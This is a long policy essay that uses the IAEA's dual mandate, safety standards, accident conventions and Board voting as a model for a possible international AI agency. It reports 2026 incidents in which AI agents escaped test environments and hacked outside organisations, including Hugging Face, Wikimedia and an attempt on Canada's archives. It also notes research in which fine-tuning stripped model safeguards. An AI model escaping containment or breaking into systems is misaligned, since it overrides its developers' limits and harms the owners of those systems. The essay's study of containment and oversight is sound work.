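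Syria is the best test of whether promotion weakens inspection. In 2008, Syria asked the agency for help with a feasibility study for a nuclear power plant while the agency was investigating claims that it had secretly built a reactor. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, said it would be inappropriate to block the project before the agency had verified the claims. The United States and several others called approval "wholly inappropriate", but the Board approved the study that November. Approving the study did not stop the investigation. ElBaradei reported the same month that inspectors had found uranium particles at the suspect site, and in 2011 the Board declared Syria in non-compliance.

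### What promotion does for the inspectors

Defenders of the dual mandate say that aid is why most members join. Only about thirty members run nuclear power stations. For most of the others, a cancer clinic or a pest-control project is the main visible benefit of membership. The State Department said it paid the full American share because doing so helped maintain support for the agency, including its safeguards. The department had an interest in defending its own policy, but its reasoning is sound, because countries that receive aid sit on the Board and vote on safeguards there.

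Aid projects also bring staff into regular contact with a country's nuclear institutions. Each project has an officer in Vienna and a national liaison officer in the recipient's government, and visiting experts see laboratories that an inspector may have no reason to enter. This ought to help the agency understand what a country can do and who can do it. But the agency probably makes little use of this contact, since it loses track of its own fellows.

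The third defence, that the agency can withdraw aid from a state that cheats, is the weakest. Iran's technical cooperation averaged about $1.4 million a year from 1997 to 2007, a small fraction of what an enrichment programme costs, and Iran went on enriching after the agency cut that aid. When the Board suspended all but medical aid to North Korea in June 1994, North Korea left the agency within days. The threat works best on governments that want aid more than a bomb, which are seldom the governments that need to be stopped.

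### Promoting AI or spreading access to it

Belfield's proposed International AI Agency would have a dual mandate, with wording adapted from Article II. It would "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of the most advanced models to peace, health and prosperity while ensuring, so far as it could, that nobody developed or deployed them unsafely. By promotion he mostly means help for countries to gain skills and computing infrastructure, and joint projects that use AI for public purposes.

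According to Hatz, Harry Law and Lewis Ho's *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (2023) draws on the political circumstances of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech. Hatz counts them among the researchers who reject copying any single institution and stress how hard software is to monitor. This difficulty matters especially for a dual mandate, because Article II relies on the agency being able to keep track of what it gives away. A research reactor stays where it is and inspectors can count its fuel, but an agency that handed out a trained model could not find out who had copied it or how they were using it.

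Atomic energy needed a promoter in the 1950s because hardly any country had a power reactor and the technology depended on governments for money, materials and knowledge. AI companies, by contrast, raise their own capital and sell worldwide. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) notes that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries. An agency with a duty to "accelerate" such an industry would add little to its growth and would have a reason to play down the dangers.

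Poor countries might still need one. The market may eventually bring them the benefits, as Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, and prices have fallen quickly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an estimate that running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, became more than 280 times cheaper between November 2022 and October 2024. But the capacity to train models remains concentrated. Gomes also cites a count that found public cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that rent out computing, in only 39 countries, 30 of which had regions with the graphics chips that AI uses. China and the United States had 49 of the regions with these chips between them, and the rest of the world had 52. Cheap access lets a ministry use a foreign model, but it doesn't let the country train its own, and the country still depends on a supplier it can't influence.

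Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that richer countries could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Each carries different risks. Money from a tax on AI profits gives nobody a dangerous capability directly. Access through a company's servers can be monitored and ended. Chips can be misused, but inspectors can look for them. Downloaded model weights are the hardest case, because the agency can never take them back. Gomes cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a few dozen training examples removed a model's safeguards within minutes.

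Gomes would let open models circulate, including in poor countries, and put checks into the chips that run them, under an international body with a role like the IAEA's. He argues that restricting open models without offering a safer alternative pushes users towards smuggled chips and services that nobody audits. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise combines redistributing economic gains and transferring technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. That is also a dual mandate, and it would need much better screening than the IAEA's technical cooperation had, because a title is not enough to assess a proposal to fine-tune a biology model for vaccine research.

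Sharing access would also create a conflict of interest that the IAEA largely avoids. The IAEA can buy a radiotherapy machine from one of several manufacturers, none of which it inspects. An AI agency would have to get advanced models or discounted computing from the few frontier companies it would also be inspecting. It would find it awkward to accuse a company that supplied half of its aid programme. Paying market prices with public money, or sharing money instead of models, would reduce the problem.

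Recipients also have reasons to distrust benefit-sharing. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* describes a historical pattern of poorer countries gaining little from international benefit-sharing or losing by it. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use it to press weaker ones into policies against their interests. Sharing appeals to an inspectorate because it can be made conditional, but to recipients those conditions look like coercion. The Statute's ban on political conditions was meant to reassure such governments, and an AI agency would probably need a similar rule.

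### One body, two bodies or separate departments

An agency that both promoted and controlled AI could offer benefits in exchange for inspection. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats sharing AI resources as a possible incentive for states that are not at the forefront to join. This exchange makes sense in the nuclear regime because a country that receives a reactor then has something to inspect. But the countries that most want help with AI have few large data centres to inspect, so aid would win the agency members and votes, but not access to the American and Chinese laboratories that matter most. The exchange would start to work only when large data centres, and the chips to fill them, spread to countries that depend on imports.

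If promotion and control were given to separate bodies, each could have a membership suited to its task. An inspectorate could begin with a handful of states and would have no aid programme to protect. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire AI systems and distribute them to underserved societies, and a separate Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set international standards for governing the most advanced models. France's national AI commission also kept the tasks apart. According to Belfield, it recommended a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to finance computing in developing countries, alongside a World AI Organization that would write binding standards.

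Separating promotion from control also has drawbacks. Governments could join the body that provides assistance and stay out of the one that inspects, unless the two treaties were linked. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expects several overlapping institutions to govern AI and warns that differences between their rules will need managing. However, *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* cautions the UN against creating an overly broad AI agency without a specific mandate.

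The UN has so far discussed AI's benefits and risks in one forum without giving anyone the power to inspect. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026) describes the two-day Global Dialogue in Geneva as an attempt to reconcile AI's benefits with its safety. The dialogue covers gaps in AI capacity between countries but excludes military uses (Chatham House, *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?*, 2025). An aid programme could grow out of such a forum fairly easily, but an inspectorate would need a separate negotiation among far fewer states.

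The third possibility is the IAEA's own arrangement, in which the Safeguards and Technical Cooperation departments have separate heads but share a Director General and a Board. The Syrian case suggests this can work, but the programme's record points to two changes. First, the safeguards staff should see every proposal in full and be able to stop it, subject to appeal to the Board. Second, a formal finding of breach should automatically suspend sensitive aid, which in Iran's case would have happened in September 2005. Governments will be slower to vote for a finding that would also cut off aid to a cancer clinic, but exempting medicine and food, as the Security Council did for Iran, would remove most of this problem.

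## Setting safety standards and reporting accidents

Besides promoting nuclear technology and verifying its peaceful use, the IAEA tries to prevent accidents. A separate department writes safety standards for reactors, radiation sources, waste and transport, and sends experts to countries that ask for a review. Its staff can assume that no government wants a reactor to melt down, whereas safeguards inspectors have to allow for governments that cheat. The staff also treat each country as responsible for its own plants, so they mostly offer advice.

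### From draft to national law

The Statute lets the IAEA apply its safety standards to its own operations and to projects it assists, and to a state's other nuclear activities only if the state asks. *AI relevant regulation IAEA*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the word "required" in the standards technically binds only the IAEA and the operations it helps. A hospital that gets a radiotherapy machine through the agency must follow the standards. A power company that buys a reactor from Russia need only follow its own country's rules. Those rules often repeat the IAEA's, and the national regulator can fine the company or shut down the reactor, which the IAEA cannot do.

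The standards have three levels. At the top, the Safety Fundamentals set out ten principles, the first of which puts the prime responsibility for safety on whoever runs the activity that creates the radiation risk. According to *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, companies and regulators can interpret the principles in their own engineering practice. Below them, the Safety Requirements state what an operator "shall" do, such as provide emergency power. The Safety Guides describe what it "should" do to comply, down to the testing of diesel generators.

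A new standard starts as a short outline from the Secretariat. Specialist committees, whose members come mostly from national regulators, review the outline, and a Commission on Safety Standards of senior regulators approves it. Staff and outside consultants then write the text, and member states usually have 120 days to comment. The committees and the commission review the revised draft. The Board adopts Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General issues Guides on his own authority. The process commonly takes several years, but by the end, the regulators who will have to apply the standard at home have already debated it.

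Other organisations can give the standards more force. *The Politics of Radiation Protection* (Rentetzi, 2022) records that the agency established its basic standards for radiation protection jointly with five other bodies, including the International Labour Organization and the World Health Organization. The IAEA can only recommend its transport rules, but the international aviation and shipping organisations have written them into their own binding codes. An airline that carries medical isotopes must therefore follow them.

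A government can also drop safety standards it has adopted. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) describes policy initiatives to weaken long-established nuclear safety practices and thresholds of acceptable risk so that companies can build plants faster. The institute sees these initiatives as undermining nuclear regulation to meet AI's demand for electricity.

### Reviews by invitation

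Since 1982 the agency has sent teams to review how power plants operate. About a dozen experts, mostly from other countries' nuclear industries, spend up to three weeks at a plant, watching the work, interviewing staff and comparing what they find with the standards. They make recommendations and usually return about 18 months later to see how the operator has responded. Since 2006 a similar service has reviewed national regulators. In both cases the government has to invite the team.

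The agency also assesses safety culture, which roughly means whether people in an organisation put safety first when it conflicts with other goals. The idea came out of the Chernobyl investigation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that IAEA teams judge it by reviewing documents and procedures on site, and cites researchers who want similar audits of AI developers. Such audits could examine claims like those in Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026), which relays a report by the Spanish outlet elDiario.es that OpenAI employees had warned managers about dangerous behaviour by the company's agents, and that the company continued its experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans.

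Plant operators have accepted stricter terms from each other than their governments have from the IAEA. After Chernobyl they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which makes regular peer reviews a condition of membership. It keeps the reports confidential, so companies can be frank with one another, but the public can't tell which plants did badly.

### What governments agreed after Chernobyl

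A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow admitted the accident that evening.

Within five months, governments had negotiated two treaties at the IAEA. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to immediately tell the IAEA and any country that might be affected about an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, along with data that help others predict where the radiation will go. States can choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The state whose reactor has failed is also the first to judge whether the accident is serious enough to report.

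The Convention on Assistance lets a state facing a nuclear accident or radiological emergency ask for experts and equipment, directly or through the IAEA. Other states decide whether they can help, and the requesting state normally directs the work on its territory.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and covers civil power reactors on land. Its members must have a regulator and a licensing system, and assess the safety of their plants. Every three years or so they report on how they comply, send each other questions and meet in Vienna to discuss the answers. The discussions are confidential, and the convention contains no penalties. Members hope that governments will strengthen weak regulators if they have to explain them to their peers.

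### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi power station off from the grid. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for waves of about 6 metres.

The IAEA had reviewed Japan's regulator in 2007, at Japan's invitation. The team praised the legal framework and judged the regulator effectively independent of the agency that promoted nuclear power, though it suggested making this clearer in law. It also wanted a clearer division of work between the regulator and a separate safety commission. In December 2008, according to an American diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks obtained, an IAEA official told a meeting in Tokyo that guidance on earthquake safety was out of date and that recent earthquakes had been stronger than some plants were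 designed to withstand.

In its 2015 report on the accident, the agency found that people across Japan's nuclear sector had assumed an accident on this scale was unthinkable. Japanese rules had fallen short of international practice on severe accidents, safety culture and the regular reassessment of hazards. Several bodies shared responsibility, and it was unclear which could issue binding orders quickly. TEPCO's own trial calculations had pointed to much higher waves, but the company did not act on them in time and the regulator did not make it do so.

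Most of these faults concern the regulator, which IAEA experts had examined only four years earlier, in 2007. Those experts noticed the right problem but described it too mildly. A compulsory visit by the same kind of team might have done no better, although a duty to publish a plan for fixing each fault would have made the team's suggestions harder to ignore.

Yukiya Amano, then Director General, proposed in June 2011 that the agency review one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. The action plan that members approved in September only "strongly encouraged" them to invite reviews. Diplomats said at the time that the United States, China and India were among those insisting that safety remain a national responsibility, while Germany and France wanted stronger measures. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require operators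 to upgrade existing plants to limit contamination after an accident. In 2015 the convention's parties instead adopted a declaration without legal force.

The governments that resisted had reasons beyond pride. A national regulator answers to its own parliament and courts, and it may check a plant less carefully if an international team has already approved it. But a bad review can also force an expensive repair or a shutdown, which gives governments a less respectable reason to prefer reviews they can decline. That self-interest, along with the charge that an agency that promotes nuclear power will be too lenient in overseeing it, explains why critics trust the IAEA's safety work less than its inspections.

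### Why states might accept AI standards sooner

A body that only set safety standards for AI would not need to trace diverted material or find secret sites, and it could start without the inspection rights that safeguards require. This makes the IAEA's safety work attractive to people who doubt states would accept an AI inspectorate. Hatz includes Cha's 2024 case study of the IAEA among the works that look to the agency as a model for setting standards, encouraging safe use and organising cooperation.

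In the nuclear case, voluntary safety standards came early, but binding safety rules came later than compulsory safeguards. The IAEA published its first safety manual, on handling radioisotopes, in 1958, a year after it opened. States accepted compulsory safeguards under the NPT in 1970, sixteen years before they accepted any general treaty on nuclear accidents, and they still refuse compulsory safety reviews. Safeguards reassured governments about their neighbours' intentions, while binding safety rules would mainly have exposed their own nuclear industries to foreign criticism.

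Accident reporting falls in between, because it takes little effort and the benefit goes to everyone else. The case for it may be stronger for AI than for nuclear power. Most of the damage from a reactor accident falls on the country that runs the reactor, but an AI agent that escapes from a test in California can break into a computer in Sydney within minutes.

Sharing safety techniques is harder. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's study of how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with Russia and China. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical work and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. An American laboratory that explained exactly how it contains its best model might also reveal a good deal about the model.

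### The scientists' letter of October 2026

On 13 October 2026 several hundred researchers published *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* in response to that year's escapes of AI models from test environments. One version of the list has 420 signatories, and Infobae counted almost 500 by 24 October. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and many computer security specialists. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* lists three organisations hacked by Anthropic's models, three companies by Google's and one by Meta's, as well as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

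They recommend that organisations building or testing models capable of cyberattacks adopt strong containment immediately, initially keeping these models entirely off the internet (airgapping). An international body, set up in consultation with governments and experts, should standardise methods of containment and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) that would allow models more outside access safely. The body should also keep a record of containment failures, which developers would have to report and which would eventually become public.

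The letter does not mention the IAEA, and the body it describes has no inspectors. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, a Reuters report, says that the proposal includes independent oversight and that the researchers argue voluntary commitments are not enough, but neither point appears in the letter. The letter says that developers "must" report failures but does not say who would compel them.

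One signatory, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, compared the body's role to the aviation industry's practice of studying crashes so that every airline can learn from them. He told Australia's public broadcaster that joint reporting need not mean one set of rules for every country, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026). He also thought that basic measures, such as isolating the test environment and limiting the system's permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches.

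Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and provide little evidence about existential risk. Even if he is right, this is hardly an objection to the proposal, since safety standards exist to prevent engineering failures. The signatories also accept that stronger test environments could have stopped the incidents.

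The nuclear industry already has something like the proposed register. National coordinators send reports of equipment failures and mistakes at power plants, including ones that hurt nobody, to a system that the IAEA runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Only people with a professional need can read the full reports, because operators write more candidly when journalists and competitors won't see them. The scientists want eventual publication, which would help outside researchers and let the public hold companies to account, but companies might then report less. Delaying publication by a year or two and keeping a separate confidential channel for near misses would reduce that risk.

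An AI register would also need a definition of a reportable failure that does not depend on the company's judgement of its severity. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4 on the IAEA's seven-level accident scale and took a month to raise it to 7. For AI, companies could be required to report any access to an outside system without its owner's permission. Outsiders could sometimes check whether companies complied, much as the Swedes detected Chernobyl, but they would miss intrusions that left no traces. According to Infobae, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, noticed OpenAI agents acting out of control on its sites, and Global News reports that a San Francisco laboratory found a failed attempt by an AI agent to hack Canada's national archives.

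### What AI standards would lack

Reactor standards rest on decades of shared measurements. Regulators in many countries require the metal tubes around the fuel to stay below about 1,200°C after a pipe breaks, because experiments show that hotter tubes react quickly with steam and turn brittle. Nobody can give a comparable limit within which an AI model will not try to leave its test environment. Scientists write of "our currently limited ability to predict" whether a model's actions will cause a security failure. *Solutions for frontier AI safety* also notes that no standards body or international organisation has supplied a shared formal definition of AI safety.

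Safety standards would be easier to write for containment than for alignment. Security engineers have long known how to disconnect a machine, restrict what a program may do and log its actions, so an agency could write a useful standard for testing dangerous models fairly soon. It would be much harder to define when a model is safe to connect to the internet, and most customers need models that are connected. The IAEA's drafting process would also be too slow, since companies replace their leading models within months. It would help to split the rules into levels, as the IAEA does, with a few lasting principles at the top and technical guides below them that a small expert group could revise quickly.

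Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues, who modelled technology races, found that investment in safety can raise overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. A certificate from an international body might have the same effect if it covered only containment and customers took it as proof that the model was safe in general.

The larger obstacle is that IAEA advice depends on national regulators to enforce it, and the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, has no equivalent regulator for AI. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reports that no federal law specifically governs these companies' models and that the Trump administration opposes binding rules that might hinder innovation. The White House accord that six companies signed in September has no formal enforcement mechanism. California, however, requires large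 developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the European Union's AI Act imposes a similar duty on providers of the most capable models. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

AI already has a form of voluntary peer review, in which companies invite Britain's AI Security Institute to test models before release. This testing depends on the US government's permission as well as the companies'. CNA reports that the Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving the institute early access, and lifted the block two days before the scientists published their letter. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had discussed with his G7 counterparts a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models. An AI agency could require the countries it helps to follow its standards, as the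 IAEA does, but the companies whose models escaped in 2026 could do without its help.

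## How the Board of Governors and General Conference decide

The General Conference and the Board decide what members pay, who may join and whether a state has broken its safeguards agreement, whereas the IAEA's safety staff mostly give advice that governments can ignore. The 35-state Board holds most of the power, unlike at many UN organisations, where the assembly of all members is the senior body. Four in five IAEA members have no seat on the Board.

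### Which body decides what

Article VI of the Statute gives the Board authority to carry out the agency's functions. The Board approves safeguards agreements, appoints the Director General and controls his work, and recommends the budget. Inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it must tell the state to correct the breach and must report the case to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.

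The General Conference mostly approves or refuses what the Board sends it. It can return a budget with recommendations but cannot write its own. It needs the Board's recommendation to admit a state, or to suspend one that persistently breaks the rules. It votes on amendments to the Statute and elects 22 of the Board's members. It may debate anything within the Statute and make recommendations, which the Board does not have to follow.

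Many of the governments that drafted the Statute in 1956 wanted the Conference to rank above the Board (Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*). India's delegate warned that a few industrial countries would dominate the Board and produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation". Since 2015 Iran has complained of the Board's "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership". Britain replies that the Board is the agency's highest policy-making body.

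The Board can act much faster than the Conference, which meets once a year. Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, any Board member can call a meeting, normally at 72 hours' notice, and any IAEA member can call one over an urgent problem with inspections. The Board meets in private unless it decides otherwise.

### Filling the 35 seats

Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight geographical areas is not represented among the ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that area. Three areas are usually unrepresented (Latin America, Africa, and South East Asia and the Pacific), so there are usually 13 designated members. They serve for one year, and the Board can designate them again indefinitely. The Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and they cannot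 stand again for the following term.

| Area | Designated (usual pattern) | Elected |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 1 | 5 |
| Western Europe | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 1 | 3 |
| Africa | 1 | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | 1 | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 1 | 1 |
| Far East | 2 | 1 |
| Shared between areas | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

Governments have never agreed how to measure "most advanced". In 1988 a working group tried allocating the Board's seats by six measures, including population, nuclear power, research, uranium production and payments to the agency, and concluded that no single measure would do. Another group in the 1990s came close to agreeing on a list of criteria but could not agree on their weights. The Board has therefore tended to designate the same countries each year. As early as 1969 the United States counted "11 de facto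 permanent members". The Board did drop one of these countries for political reasons in 1977, when it replaced South Africa, which had Africa's most advanced nuclear programme but was under apartheid, with Egypt.

The regional groups largely decide who gets the elected seats, since each usually agrees whose turn it is before the Conference votes. The Statute lists the areas without assigning countries to them, and no group has to admit any country. A state outside every group cannot be elected. Kazakhstan spent three decades trying to join a group. In 2025 it announced that it would run for the Far East seat against the Philippines, and the Far East group then agreed to admit it. Mayhew counts twelve states, including Israel, that still have no group.

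### Majorities, abstentions and arrears

Press accounts often misstate the majority the Board needs to pass a resolution. In *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), Andrea Stricker of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, writes that a resolution needs two-thirds of the Board's 35 members. That would be 24 votes, but the Iran resolution she was describing passed with 23.

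The Statute, as reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, requires a two-thirds majority of Board members "present and voting" to set the budget. The Board's own rules extend this requirement to a few other decisions, chiefly appointing the Director General and changing the rules themselves. All other decisions, including findings of non-compliance, take a simple majority of those present and voting. The Board could also decide by simple majority to require two-thirds for a new category of question.

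Two-thirds of the governors must be present, and a tied proposal fails. Abstentions do not count as votes, so a proposal can pass with the support of fewer than half of the Board's members. This happened in 2011, when the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions.

The General Conference also decides most questions by simple majority. It needs a two-thirds majority for financial questions, for amendments to the Statute and for suspending a member.

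A member loses its vote in both bodies if its unpaid dues equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two years. The Conference can restore the vote if circumstances beyond the member's control prevented payment. The rule is lenient, because a government can fall more than a year behind and still vote on the budget.

### Why the Board has stayed at 35

The Board has grown more slowly than the agency's membership. It had 23 seats for about 60 members in 1957 and has 35 for 182 today, so the share of members with a seat has fallen from 38% to 19%. Governments enlarged the Board in 1963 and 1973, and added a seat for China when it joined in 1984. The Board recommended China's seat unanimously and without discussion, when poorer countries had been asking for more elected seats for seven years.

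Those countries had to wait until 1999 for the Conference to approve an amendment, which would create a Board of 43 seats, 18 designated and 25 elected. The amendment has never entered into force because its two conditions have both proved very hard to meet.

Two-thirds of all members must accept any amendment to the Statute through their own constitutional procedures. The IAEA reported 42 acceptances in 2005, and by 2025 there were 68. But the number needed grows with membership and has risen almost as fast, from 96 in 2007 to 120 in 2025. With 182 members, it is now 122. A second amendment approved in 1999, which would only let the agency budget for two years at a time, has not entered into force either, according to the IAEA. No government would lose a seat because of it, so much of the delay must come from the procedure itself and from lack of interest.

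The other condition, which applies only to the Board amendment, is that the Board and then the Conference must each approve, by 90% of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to an area. Arab governments insisted in 1998 that Israel should not join the Middle East and South Asia group before a comprehensive peace in the region. The 90% threshold gave them a safeguard, since four votes against would defeat the list on the Board if all 35 members voted. Diplomats have suggested placing Israel in Western Europe, without success. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some said the subject was too sensitive for one to exist, and others said there were several.

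Wealthier countries, many of which sit on the Board every year, have generally been less eager to enlarge it. But most of the states without a group have not accepted the amendment either. Eight extra seats would only slightly improve each of these states' chances of serving, which is a weak reason to take a treaty change through parliament.

### Consensus, blocs and lobbying

Diplomats in Vienna prefer to adopt resolutions by consensus, a habit they call the "Vienna spirit". The chair consults delegations and regional groups, the sponsors soften the text until nobody objects strongly enough to demand a vote, and the chair declares it adopted. A government that dislikes the text can say so for the record without blocking it. Consensus makes it harder for an accused state to dismiss a resolution as the work of its enemies, but it often weakens the text and delays it by several months. The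 Board adopted its resolutions on Iran by consensus from 2003 until August 2005.

Consensus tends to break down when the accused state has supporters on the Board. In April 1993 the Board voted 28 to 2 to report North Korea to the Security Council, with China and Libya against and four members abstaining. Russia and China voted against the finding on Syria in 2011, and against later resolutions on Iran, and lost each time. No Board member has a veto, so permanent members of the Security Council have one vote each, like every other member.

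Political blocs cut across the geographical areas. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, agrees common statements before meetings. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority", and wanted equal thirds for socialist, capitalist and neutral states. Belgium warned in 1985 that no reform would succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third". On today's Board the United States, Canada, the eight Western European members, Japan and Australia hold 12 seats, exactly enough to block a budget or the appointment of a Director General if every Board member votes. They could not block a finding of non-compliance, which needs only a simple majority.

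That leaves a group of elected members with no strong interest in a dispute, and both sides lobby them. Before a vote in November 2024, Iran's foreign minister telephoned his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, according to Iran International, a Persian-language news channel based in London. A government under pressure from both sides can abstain. Because abstentions don't count, they help whichever side has more firm votes, which on Iran has been the Western side.

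### India's votes on Iran

India's votes in 2005 and 2006 show the effect such pressure can have. India has held a designated seat since 1957, although it never joined the NPT. On 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that the United States would seek to open civil nuclear trade with India. The trade required a change in American law, and members of Congress soon made clear that they would consider India's policy towards Iran. India had friendly relations with Iran and was negotiating to buy its gas.

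On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions. Russia, China and most of the non-aligned members abstained, but India voted in favour. In its explanation of vote, India said it did not agree that Iran should be declared non-compliant, but supported the resolution because the text put off a report to the Security Council and left time for diplomacy.

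In January 2006, before the Board voted on reporting Iran to the Security Council, the American ambassador in New Delhi, David Mulford, told an Indian news agency that the nuclear agreement would probably die in Congress if India did not vote against Iran. India rejected any link between the two, and the US embassy said he had been giving a personal view. On 4 February the resolution passed by 27 votes to three, with five abstentions, and India again voted in favour. Bush visited New Delhi a month later and agreed the plan to separate India's civilian reactors from its military ones. Congress changed the law in December, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted its exemption in 2008. Stephen Rademaker, who had been a senior State Department official at the time, said in 2007 that the United States had coerced the votes.

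India also had its own reasons to support the resolutions. It did not want another nuclear-armed state in the region, and Iran had bought centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's Pakistani network. Both resolutions would have passed without India's vote, but its support was valuable because it divided the non-aligned members and made the case against Iran look less like a Western campaign.

The finding rested on good evidence. Inspectors had established that Iran concealed nuclear work for about 18 years, and ElBaradei had reported this to the Board in 2003. American pressure helped determine when the Board reached this correct finding and how large the majority was. Under the same rules, a powerful state could as easily protect a guilty ally by offering favours to a dozen undecided governments.

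### Who would sit on an AI agency's board

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, studied the governance of the IAEA and four other arrangements: the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear missiles, the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and sensitive technology. They found that such bodies often reserve seats for technologically advanced states while guaranteeing places to every region. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, for example, gives each region a fixed number of seats on its 41-member council and reserves a set share of those for the states with the region's most advanced chemical industries.

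For AI, they suggest giving the leading nations permanent seats or extra decision-making power, and they name only the United States and China. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, so the IAEA had no trouble filling ten places for advanced states. An AI agency that copied the formula would designate the two leaders and then have to choose among countries far behind them. Britain could point to its research laboratories, France to its own models and the United Arab Emirates to its data centres. Under the regional rule, the agency would also have to seat the most advanced states in Africa and Latin America, which now have little for it to inspect.

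A measurable criterion would avoid the IAEA's arguments over which states are "most advanced". In 1982 Spain proposed designating states by nuclear generating capacity, using figures checked by the agency, and increasing the number of seats automatically as membership grew. An AI agency could use the computing power installed in each country. But a data centre in the Gulf may belong to an American company and train American models, so this would give seats to states that merely host the hardware. Counting by the nationality of the developer would bring the list back to the United States and China.

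Countries that supply essential equipment would also have a claim to board seats. The early IAEA Board had two rotating seats for uranium producers, which Belgium defended by arguing that the agency could not exist without the producers' contributions. The Netherlands could make the same argument today because its company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. So could Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips. But Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after the UN recognised Beijing in 1971, and a UN agency for AI would almost certainly exclude it too. IAEA inspectors still work in Taiwan under a separate arrangement. Governments abolished the uranium seats in 1973, so supplier seats for AI should have an expiry date.

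The founders of an AI agency could avoid the trouble over the 1999 amendment by assigning every state to a region in the founding treaty and letting the members change the size of the board by vote, without national ratification. They would also have to decide what role to give companies, which know far more about advanced AI than most governments. The IAEA's rules let the Board invite any organisation or individual to attend a meeting, and an AI agency could hear from developers in the same way without giving them a vote.

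### Would the leading AI states accept majority votes?

A board without a veto can reach a finding over a great power's objection. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, requires consensus for every decision. Wasil and colleagues report that Russia has used this rule to obstruct updates to the control lists, and that the other members could not expel it without unanimous support. They conclude that relying on consensus can lead to gridlock, although Wassenaar is their only clear example. The IAEA Board also usually decides by consensus, but this is less risky because any member can call for a vote.

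The nuclear-weapon states could accept majority voting at the IAEA because their exemption from compulsory safeguards meant the Board was very unlikely to judge them. If the Board reports one of their allies, they can still veto sanctions in the Security Council. An AI agency, by contrast, would spend much of its time judging the United States and China.

The United States once suspended its participation in the IAEA after losing a vote. In September 1982, the year after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor, the General Conference narrowly refused to accept the Israeli delegation's credentials. The American delegates walked out, and the United States, which was paying about a quarter of the agency's budget, suspended its participation for several months. American governments have hardly become more willing to be outvoted since then, and the stakes would be higher in an AI agency, which would rule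 on companies that Washington regards as a national asset.

Other organisations have given powerful members more protection. At the International Monetary Fund, votes depend largely on the size of a country's economy, and the most important decisions need 85% of the vote, so the United States can block them alone. An AI agency with the same rule would need to give China similar blocking power, and each country could then block any finding against itself. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers a better model for inspections. Its council needs a two-thirds majority for most substantive decisions, but a short-notice "challenge" inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote within 12 hours to stop it. An accused state therefore needs the support of a large majority, rather than a small minority, to keep inspectors out.

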